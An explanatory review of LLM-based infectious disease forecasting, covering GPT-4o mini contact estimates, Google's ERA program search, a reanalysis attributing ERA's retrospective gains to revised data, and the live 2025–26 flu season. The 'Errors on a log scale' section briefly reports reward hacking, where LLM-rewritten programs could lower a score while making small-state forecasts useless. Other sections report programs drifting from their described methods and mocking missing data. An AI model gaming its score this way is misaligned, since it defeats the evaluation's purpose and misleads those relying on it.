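A correcting factor of 1.59 means that the epidemic model had to scale GPT-4o mini's contacts up by 59% to match hospital admissions. GPT-4o mini followed the ups and downs in the mobility data most closely but needed the largest upward correction, while Gemini needed the smallest.

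All three LLMs estimated that daily contacts fell from 12.7 per person before the pandemic to between 3.1 and 3.8 in the first lockdown, close to the mobility-based figure of 3.4. Their average estimates for the second lockdown varied more, from 4.0 to 5.8. They estimated that adolescents' contacts fell by 62–80% in the second lockdown, compared with 53% in the mobility data. The prompt may partly explain this difference, since "some categories of schools required to close" doesn't specify which schools.

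With the correcting factor, even the unchanged pre-pandemic contacts reproduced total admissions to within about 2%, so a good fit to the total is weak evidence that the contacts are right. Admissions by age group are more informative because Mao and colleagues did not use them in the fit. The unchanged contacts overestimated adult admissions by 24% and underestimated senior admissions by 10%. GPT-4o mini reduced these errors to 10% and 3%. The mobility data also did well, particularly for adults and seniors, and no source was best for every age group.

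An LLM thus offers no clear benefit for reconstructing contacts that mobility data already capture. It may have an advantage in forecasting, where those data do not yet exist, but only GPT-4o mini has been tested on that task.

### What GPT-4o mini may have known

As with PandemicLLM, the LLM's training text probably described the epidemic it had to simulate. The main prompts left out the date and the name of the disease, but they named France, gave exact counts, and listed the rules in force. The LLM could have identified the period as autumn 2020 from those details.

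Mao and colleagues repeated the forecasts with more and less of this information. The average WIS rose from 1,298 to 1,380 when they removed the country's name and replaced the counts with descriptions such as "a high level", and fell to 1,241 when they named COVID-19 and gave the date. Identifying the epidemic may have helped slightly, but even the forecasts made with the least information scored far better than the mobility-based model.

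GPT-4o mini therefore probably did not rely on recognising the specific week. The October failures also suggest this, because a model that had memorised the second lockdown could have cut contacts in advance.

Even the most disguised prompt closely resembles COVID-19, since it describes a respiratory epidemic with stay-at-home orders and 33 weeks of restrictions. A subtler kind of hindsight is harder to exclude, because GPT-4o mini may have learned from articles and studies published after 2020 how much people reduce their contacts in a lockdown. Forecasters at the time had no model with that knowledge, so GPT-4o mini's scores probably overstate what they could have achieved.

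In a future pandemic, the same knowledge would be a legitimate advantage if people behaved much as they did during COVID-19. It could mislead if, for example, the disease mainly endangered children, because parents might keep them at home before any school closed. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out that training text influenced the results, and that GABLE still needs testing in a new epidemic.

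## Language models that write forecasting programs

GABLE needs hundreds of answers from an LLM for every week it simulates. An LLM can instead write a forecasting program, which then makes forecasts from past counts without the LLM. Google built such a system, called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). Aygün and colleagues reported that, in a retrospective test on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, ERA's programs had an 11% lower mean WIS than the US hub's ensemble. Two forecasting researchers later showed that most or all of this advantage probably came from corrected data, which the hub's teams did not have when they made their forecasts.

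### How ERA searches for a program

Forecasting teams spend much of their time trying out variations of a model, and ERA automates this trial and error. In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, which appeared when *Nature* published the paper on 19 May 2026, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) called this process one of the most time-consuming parts of scientific research.

ERA gives an LLM a description of the task, a program to improve and that program's score. The LLM rewrites the program, and ERA runs the new version on past data in an isolated environment and calculates its WIS. ERA then picks one of the programs it has so far for the LLM to rewrite next. For COVID-19, the example program in the prompt predicted the average of past values, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 2,000 programs in each search.

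If ERA always picked the best program so far, it could waste hundreds of attempts on an idea with no room left for improvement. It therefore uses a tree search, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero. Each program is a branch of the one the LLM rewrote to produce it, and ERA can return to any of them. It picks the program $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i + \frac{c}{n}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V_i}$$

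Here $r_i$ is the program's rank by score, taken to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and $n$ is the number of programs so far. $V_i$ counts the program and all its descendants, and $N$ is the sum of these counts across the tree. The constant $c$, which Aygün and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search favours programs with few descendants.

Suppose the tree has 1,000 programs and $N$ is 10,000. The second term is 0.05 for a program that the LLM has never rewritten and 0.002 for one with 48 descendants. One place in the ranking is worth about 0.001, so ERA will pick the first program even if it ranks almost 50 places below the second.

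Aygün and colleagues compared this search with taking the best of many independent attempts by the same LLM. The task was to forecast influenza, and the table shows the best WIS from three runs of each method:

| LLM | Best independent attempt | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.6 | 93.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
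| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4 | 72.7 |

Tree search helped most LLMs considerably, but Claude's gain was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs, which was typically about one point. Tree search lowered scores effectively on the weeks used to choose the programs, but these scores don't measure how well the programs would forecast a later season.

Having a program make the forecast avoids some problems LLMs have when they forecast directly. The program processes counts as numbers instead of tokens, and anyone can read its code or run it again. Gemini may have learned from its training text how the season went, as Qwen3 probably had for earlier waves, but this could affect the forecast only through the code.

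The disadvantage is that the programs could not use text. Their only inputs were past hospital admissions and each state's population, so they had no information about new variants or policies. The LLM contributed knowledge of forecasting methods, but any warning of a turning point had to come from the admission counts.

### Copies and hybrids of the hub's models

ERA can also start from an existing idea. Aygün and colleagues chose eight models from the COVID-19 hub and gave ERA the short descriptions that the teams had published:

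| Hub model | Method |
|---|---|
| CEPH-Rtrend_covid | Estimates $R_t$ from admissions and applies the renewal equation |
| UMass-ar6_pooled | Autoregression on six past values, with the same weights in every state |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Several autoregressions fitted to the latest 21 days |
| CMU-climate_baseline | Range of past values at the same time of year, from 2022 onwards |
| UMass-gbqr | Gradient boosting |
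| JHU_CSSE-CSSE_Ensemble | Exponential smoothing for states, LSTMs for regions and the country |
| OHT_JHU-nbxd | Neural network |
| UM-DeepOutbreak | Neural network |

Six of ERA's eight versions scored better than the originals. The other two lacked outside data that the original models had used.

Aygün and colleagues then formed all 28 possible pairs of the eight models. For each pair, an LLM explained how the two programs differed, and ERA searched for a hybrid that used the best parts of both. The researchers also used two other Google systems, Deep Research and AI co-scientist, to propose new methods for ERA to try.

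Of about 50 programs, 14 beat the hub's ensemble: ten hybrids, one of the eight copies, two programs based on ideas from Deep Research and one based on an idea from AI co-scientist. The successful hybrids most often included the seasonal CMU-climate_baseline or the simple autoregression from UMass. The best hybrid combined the seasonal model with the renewal equation.

Combining a seasonal model with recent counts is sensible because past winters show roughly when admissions tend to peak, and recent counts show how large the current wave is. A program with both could forecast the peak of a winter wave before the counts start to fall. But the seasonal model covers only the years since 2022, and it would help little with a new variant that arrived in July.

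Many of the programs were also less varied than their descriptions suggest. Experts who read the code found that several hybrids turned one parent model into extra inputs for gradient boosting. One hybrid used the renewal-equation model only to calculate a few of these inputs. AI co-scientist had proposed a neural network that represented links between states, but ERA wrote an autoregression using gradient boosting.

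Some of the new methods required data that ERA did not have. A program designed to use wastewater and genetic data made mock requests to a data service, and another simulated the behavioural data it needed. The experts still judged that both programs followed their instructions. Neither program could benefit from the early warning that real wastewater or behavioural data might provide, so their scores don't show whether such data would improve forecasts.

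The evidence that 14 programs beat the ensemble is also weak. It comes from forecasts made on only three dates, 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. The ensemble's mean WIS on those dates was 12.85, less than half its average for the season, so this was probably a quiet period. The best hybrid scored 11.63, about 9% lower, while nine programs did worse than persistence. With about 50 programs and three consecutive weeks, some could easily have beaten the ensemble by chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the best hybrid had already ranked second on the six earlier weeks that Aygün and colleagues used to choose programs.

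### The 2024–25 season

The 11% improvement comes from a different, much longer test, in which Aygün and colleagues ran 14 searches, one for every two weeks of the season. Each time, they looked for the program with the lowest WIS on the preceding six weeks of forecasts, then used it to forecast the next two. The programs predicted admissions for the hub's 52 states and territories at all four of its horizons. Aygün and colleagues called the resulting forecasts Google Retrospective.

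Its mean WIS was 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the ensemble, and it did better in most states. On the three April dates, however, its score was 14.39, which was worse than the ensemble's.

Testing the chosen programs on later weeks is good practice, because when 2,000 programs compete on six weeks of data, part of the winner's score will be due to luck, and the later weeks show how much. But every program in the test used admissions as they stood on 1 May 2025. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged "ignoring potential differences" from the data available on each forecast date.

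The published schedule may also have exposed the search to later information. The first search chose its program using forecasts dated up to 9 November 2024, and the program's test began with forecasts dated 16 November. The forecasts dated 9 November extended to the end of the month. If the search scored them at every horizon, it chose the program partly on outcomes from weeks that the program was then tested on, which a forecaster working live could not have done. The effect on the results is unknown, but it was probably smaller than the effect of the corrected counts, which the programs used directly.

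### How a later correction helps a forecast

Some hospitals report late and others correct their figures, so the newest count is the least reliable. Suppose that a state had 90 admissions last week and at first reports 81 for this week. Late reports later raise this week's figure to 99. Next week's count turns out to be 110. The table compares two simple forecasts, persistence and constant growth, made with each version of the data:

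| Data used | This week's count | Persistence forecast | Error | Constant-growth forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 81 | 81 | 29 | 73 | 37 |
| Corrected | 99 | 99 | 11 | 109 | 1 |

A team that used the constant-growth method at the time would have missed by 37. A researcher who ran the same method a few months later would have missed by 1 and might conclude that their model was better. The first count also made a rise look like a fall. Corrections can therefore make a retrospective forecast look especially good at a turning point, when the latest count is the strongest evidence of the epidemic's direction.

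Corrected data can also cause a search to select the wrong program. In this example, constant growth looks much better than persistence on the corrected figures but does worse on the first-published ones. ERA chose its programs using data in which the latest count was nearly always right. In live use, a program chosen this way might react too strongly to a count that would later be revised.

Forecasters have long known about this problem. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, uses the term "pseudo real time" for tests that leave out later weeks but use the latest version of the data for earlier ones, and warns that these tests may exaggerate performance. The remedy is to give each model the data as they stood on the forecast date and score its forecasts against the corrected figures. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) calls this simulated real-time forecasting.

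Even so, *Back2Future* (2021), a study of revisions in COVID-19 data, found that few researchers had paid attention to them. McDonald and colleagues did, and found that using final figures could make their forecasts look 10% better, which is close to ERA's entire advantage over the ensemble.

Days after the preprint appeared in September 2025, a University of Virginia researcher who had submitted forecasts to the hub discussed it in *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025). The researcher found the results intriguing but warned that models with strong retrospective records had often failed in live forecasting, partly because health departments fill in and correct their figures afterwards.

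The referees for *Nature* did not raise the issue in the reports published in its *Peer Review File* (2026). One of them worried that ERA had been lucky to predict low, steady values during a quiet period, and asked for plots comparing its forecasts with the ensemble's. Aygün and colleagues added the plots and concluded from them that the gains came from better prediction "rather than statistical artifacts".

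### The reanalysis

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, interpret the same plots differently. In Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly failed to line up with the counts just before them, as one would expect if the teams had started from figures that were later revised.

The timing of ERA's gains also looked suspicious. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024 accounted for 28% of its total advantage over the season. The ensemble's mean WIS that week was 73 and ERA's was 49. Hospital data are especially prone to revision around the holidays, so the revisions may explain this gap, rather than ERA being better in difficult weeks.

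Bracher and Funk obtained the forecasts from Aygün and colleagues and compared the counts available on each date with the final ones. They then sorted 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the latest count later changed:

| Later change in the latest count | Share of state-weeks | ERA's relative WIS (ensemble = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
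| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble did equally well where the patient count was barely revised, but ERA's error was 31% lower where the count changed by more than a quarter. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions in number of patients produced 20% of ERA's total advantage. In those weeks, the mean WIS was 189 for the ensemble and 88 for ERA.

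Sorting state-weeks by the change in the number of admissions, instead of the percentage change, gives a similar result. ERA's advantage was 2% in the 61% of state-weeks where the latest count changed by at most ten admissions, and 19% where it changed by more than 25.

Bracher and Funk conclude that the use of corrected data can explain virtually all of the improvement. They are probably right, but their table doesn't quite prove it. ERA was still 8% better where the count changed by only 1–5%, and its advantage did not grow steadily with the size of the revision. Weeks with large revisions may also have differed in other ways that suited ERA's programs. Rerunning ERA's searches on archived first-published counts would settle the question, but Bracher and Funk only reanalysed the existing forecasts.

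The tie in unrevised weeks could also overstate ERA's skill. Hub teams do not know when they forecast whether the latest count will be revised, so they have reason to use wider intervals every week. If the count stays the same, the wider intervals worsen their scores. ERA's programs had learned from corrected figures, so their training gave no reason to widen the intervals. Aygün and colleagues noted that ERA's intervals for April were much narrower than the ensemble's and presented this as a strength.

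Still, roughly matching the ensemble would be a considerable achievement, since individual models rarely do so over a whole season. ERA used one program at a time, written by an LLM without a team of modellers to refine it. Google may have seen the result this way too, as Google Research (2026) wrote in April that ERA could "retrospectively match or outperform" existing tools.

The retrospective test provides little evidence about turning points, because neither Aygün and colleagues nor Bracher and Funk scored rising, peak and falling weeks separately. Revisions may also have distorted the comparison most when the trend was changing.

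Aygün and colleagues shared their data for the reanalysis but do not appear to have published a reply. Bracher and Funk say they do not mean to cast doubt on the method itself. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) later tested a revised version in real time in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, and Bracher and Funk describe the results as convincing. They advise others to test new models prospectively on the hubs, or else to reconstruct the data exactly as forecasters had them.

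## The live influenza season of 2025–26

For the 2025–26 season, Google submitted forecasts from a revised version of ERA to the US hubs in real time, so they could not have benefited from counts corrected later or from training text that described the outcome. Google's ensemble ranked first among the influenza models, and CDC's official FluSight ensemble ranked seventh. It is less clear whether Google's forecasts were also the best when admissions suddenly rose or fell.

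### A good rank and two missed turns

CDC collected forecasts of weekly influenza admissions from 22 November 2025 to 20 May 2026 for the country, all 50 states, and Washington, DC. Thirty-four teams submitted 53 models. CDC scored the 39 that supplied at least 75% of the requested forecasts, and classed each as statistical, mechanistic, AI/machine learning, or ensemble. Its main measure was relative WIS, with persistence as the baseline.

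The season was moderately severe. Admissions began to rise in mid-November and peaked nationally at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The official ensemble was one of only 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, but its 50% and 95% prediction intervals missed both the increase in late December and the drop in mid-January. Lopez and colleagues found the same weakness in the COVID-19 ensemble.

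A forecast can miss a rise badly and still beat the baseline. Suppose admissions jump from 30,000 to 40,000 in a week. The ensemble's median is 34,000, with a 95% interval from 30,000 to 38,000. The persistence baseline has a median of 30,000 and an interval from 24,000 to 36,000. Calculated from these medians and intervals, the WIS is about 3,470 for the ensemble and 6,200 for persistence. The ensemble's relative WIS is therefore 0.56, an excellent score even though admissions were above its 95% interval.

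### Google's first place

Shamsi (2026) announced the result in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day CDC published its evaluation. Bracher and Funk, outside critics of Google's earlier retrospective test, confirm the result and report that Google's ensemble topped the leaderboard for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV.

CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists Google's model, so Google was taking part before the steep rise and its record covers both turns that the official ensemble missed. Google's ensemble and the official one were not entirely separate, because CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) includes Google's model among the official ensemble's members, but a single member can barely move a median of dozens of models.

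The main change from the earlier system was in how Google used the programs. In the 2024–25 test, Aygün and colleagues selected one program for each forecasting period. For 2025–26, Martinson and colleagues combined several programs that used different methods. Averaging avoids having to rely on one program's possibly lucky score, but how much it helps depends on how similar the programs' errors are. If each program's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two programs have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ programs has errors with a standard deviation of

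$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging ten programs cuts the typical error by 39% if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, but by only 5% if it is 0.9. The correlation probably rises at a turning point, so averaging is likely to help least then.

Google's lead over the hubs' own ensembles may have been small. Martinson and colleagues write that their ensemble "consistently matched or outperformed" the hubs' ensembles, which suggests that some comparisons were close. Five other models also finished above the official influenza ensemble, so beating it was not unusual that season.

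Coming first was more impressive. Some model has to come first every season, but if all 39 had been equally good, each would have had about a 2.6% chance of doing so. Luck is an even less likely explanation for leading in three diseases at once, although the three results are not fully independent because they come from the same system in the same winter.

Martinson and colleagues also report that the system coped with a "cold start" for RSV, where it had little past data. This result is more relevant to a new disease than the influenza result is. An LLM can use some background knowledge, such as the fact that RSV usually returns in winter, that a purely statistical program would have to learn from counts.

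### Errors on a log scale

Martinson and colleagues also tested their search setup retrospectively. They found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

The ordinary WIS leaves room for this because large states dominate the average. Take two states with 4,000 and 40 admissions a week, and a program whose forecasts are 10% too high in both. The LLM then rewrites the program, which lowers the error to 9% in the large state and raises it to 90% in the small one:

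| | Large state | Small state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in admissions, before | 400 | 4 | 404 |
| Error in admissions, after | 360 | 36 | 396 |
| Error on a log scale, before | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| Error on a log scale, after | 0.086 | 0.642 | 0.73 |

A search that minimised the error in admissions would keep the new version even though its forecasts for the small state are now useless, whereas one that used the log scale would reject it.

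The choice of scale also affects which turning points matter. If admissions grow at a rate $r$ per week and a program assumes a rate $\hat r$, its error $h$ weeks ahead on the log scale is

$$|\ln \hat y - \ln y| = |\hat r - r|\,h$$

A program that misjudges the growth rate by 0.1 has an error of 0.2 after two weeks, whether the state has 50 admissions or 5,000. Missing the start of a wave therefore counts as much as missing its peak, whereas the start would hardly count if errors were measured in admissions. This scoring should favour programs that detect a wave early.

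The log scale also has drawbacks. It gives more weight to random variation in small states, and it measures relative error, whereas hospitals have to plan beds for the actual number of patients. For any single state and week, though, the best possible quantiles are the same on both scales, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the outcomes. The scale matters when a search has to choose between imperfect programs that do well in different places.

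### A judge for the code

The search also used an automated judge to check whether each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement. Martinson and colleagues report that this kept the programs faithful to their assigned theories. The earlier system had needed such a check because many of its programs were less varied than their descriptions suggested.

A program can forecast well without being faithful to a theory, so the judge could exclude some good programs. The judge is probably more useful for an ensemble. If ten programs with different descriptions have all drifted towards the same method, their errors will be highly correlated and averaging them will achieve little. Ensuring that a transmission model remains one gives the ensemble at least one member that can predict slower growth as people become immune, instead of continuing the latest trend.

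### Turning points or the average

Google's ensemble ranked first over the season as a whole. It could have done so by forecasting best around the peak, or by being slightly better than the others in the many weeks when little changed. It could also have missed both turning points, but by less than its rivals did.

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which submits its own model to FluSight, publishes charts of how scores changed over time. The charts run to February 2026 and include Google's ensemble and a second Google model, but they show averages over a moving eight-week window. The rise in late December and the fall in mid-January were only about three weeks apart, so most windows that include one also include the other, along with several less eventful weeks. A model that predicted the fall but missed the rise could have much the same average score as one that was moderately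 good throughout.

It is therefore not yet known whether Google's ensemble led at the turning points. FluSight's forecasts are public, so researchers could find out by comparing scores in each phase of the epidemic, as Lopez and colleagues did for COVID-19. But the evidence would still come from a single national wave.

*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) also offers some live evidence on whether information beyond past counts would have helped. It examines 16 weekly markets on US influenza hospitalisations, in which traders could use news, expert opinion and the published forecasts. The markets ranked at only the 17th percentile of FluSight's submissions, and the official ensemble beat them on every score. When the study combined the market and ensemble forecasts, the best weight for the markets was zero.

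This counts against the idea that people with access to all the news will easily beat a good ensemble. However, the markets opened in January, after the national peak, so we can't tell from them whether traders would have foreseen the December rise, when an early warning would have been most useful.

### How much one season can show

*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) compared statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid models over ten seasons, from 2014–15 to 2024–25, leaving out 2020–21. No type was consistently the best, which is a reason to be cautious about any single winner. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones while the target was influenza-like illness, but there was no longer a consistent difference once FluSight changed its target to hospital admissions in 2021–22.

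The official ensemble was among the top forecasts every year but seldom ranked first. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) places it second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. Its rank of seventh out of 39 is in line with that record. The difficulty of the task varies widely between seasons. In the same study, only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, compared with 12 of 18 a year later.

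Individual models can move much further in the rankings. Influpaint, which treats an influenza season as an image and fills in the missing weeks, ranked 24th of 27 on WIS in 2023–24 and was among the top models a year later, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). Its developers had improved the method in between, so the rise was not just chance. Still, anyone judging the approach by its 2023–24 rank would have dismissed it too soon. Bracher and Funk similarly warn that relative performance "can fluctuate markedly over time", and cite this as one reason Google's live success does not contradict their criticism of the earlier test.

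Experience from COVID-19 suggests that CDC should wait before giving Google's model more weight in the official ensemble. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) notes that weighting models by past performance worked well for deaths, where the models' skill was stable, but less well for cases, where it varied from week to week. One winning season is not enough to show whether the skill of Google's model is stable.

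Hines and colleagues also found that teams tended to be more accurate the more years they had taken part, and the link was statistically significant in four seasons. Practice may improve forecasts, but teams with poor models may also be more likely to drop out. Either way, Google's result is notable because it came in what appears to have been the system's first live season. The system's search may replace some of the experience that teams gain by trying and rejecting ideas over many winters, but the project still drew on such experience, since Martinson's co-authors include Nicholas Reich, who has helped to lead the US hubs for years.

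### Peaks in Germany and New Zealand

Forecasts in Germany were also good on average and poor at the peak. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (2026) evaluates eight models that forecast visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections and hospital admissions for severe ones in real time. Most models beat simple baselines, and their prediction intervals generally had about the right coverage. But many predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. They predicted that hospital admissions would start to fall in late January, but the decline began in mid-February. The ensemble was among the best forecasts but, unlike in earlier projects, did not consistently beat the individual models.

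Flat curves do not necessarily mean that the models misunderstood the epidemic. Suppose a forecaster knows that admissions will peak at 1,000 a week but thinks the peak is equally likely to come in any of the next three weeks:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the peak is in week 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 500 |
| If the peak is in week 2 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |
| If the peak is in week 3 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
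| Median forecast | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Every possible epidemic reaches 1,000, yet the median forecast is a flat line at 800. That line is the right median for each week separately, but a hospital that read it as a likely course for the epidemic would prepare for 20% too few patients at the peak. The intervals would help only if they included 1,000.

The early downturn may have a different cause. A model can estimate the date of the peak from past winters and from the current data. If the two estimates are independent and have standard errors of $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_c$, the best combination gives past winters a weight of

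$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_p^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + 1/\sigma_c^2}$$

If past winters predict the peak date with a standard error of three weeks and the current data predict it with a standard error of six, a combined estimate gives past winters 80% of the weight. Its standard error is 2.7 weeks, less than half that of the current data alone, which is a large improvement in most years. But if past winters point to a peak at the end of January and the current data point to one four weeks later, the combined forecast is less than a week after the end of January. A model that relies on history this way will predict a decline too early in a late season. This would fit the result of the German evaluation, though the evaluation does not establish that it happened.

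In New Zealand, the errors were in the opposite direction. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) compares estimates made during the 2025 season with those made after it. For influenza and RSV, the two differed most near the peaks, when the real-time estimates suggested the epidemics were still growing. Forecasts of COVID-19 also lagged the rise at the start of the season.

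### Why a new pandemic would be harder

Influenza forecasters have data from many past seasons. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, a study of whether some diseases and seasons are inherently harder to predict, uses California influenza data going back to 2000, but its laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 admissions begin only in 2022. In March 2020, forecasters had no past COVID-19 waves to use. In the example above, they would have had only the estimate from current data, with its standard error of six weeks. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that there will be a peak, and the case counts in Spain left this in doubt.

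CDC published an outlook for the 2025–26 respiratory season in August 2025, before the season began. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the overall peak fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases, though familiar, did not behave as experts had expected. The official ensemble's failure in December is therefore a better guide to how forecasts would perform in a future pandemic than its good average is, because dozens of teams that could not anticipate a steep rise in a disease that returns almost every winter are unlikely to do better with an unfamiliar one.

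Turning points in seasonal influenza also have different causes from those in a pandemic. Governments do not normally close schools and businesses nationwide because of seasonal influenza, and most people do not stay at home to avoid it. A program that has learned how influenza usually rises and falls therefore has no examples from which to estimate the effect of such changes.

Program search also has difficulty early in a pandemic because it scores programs on past weeks. If an outbreak has grown in all of those weeks, a program that always predicts growth can get the best score, and no data will contradict it until growth stops. Combining several programs reduces this risk, as long as some of them can predict a downturn.

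Google's results for the other two diseases narrow the gap only slightly. By 2025, there were years of data on COVID-19, and most people had some immunity from infection or vaccination. The RSV test had little data, but doctors had known the disease for decades. An LLM asked to write a program for a new virus would have to guess at its seasonality, its severity and how long people stay infectious.

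Simulated epidemics could supply some of the missing history. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that Influpaint did best when 70% of its training examples were simulations and 30% were real surveillance data. For a new disease, developers could simulate thousands of outbreaks with different transmission rates, infectious periods and public responses before the first wave peaked. The model's training data would then include many possible turning points, but the probability it assigned to each would depend on the assumptions in the simulations.
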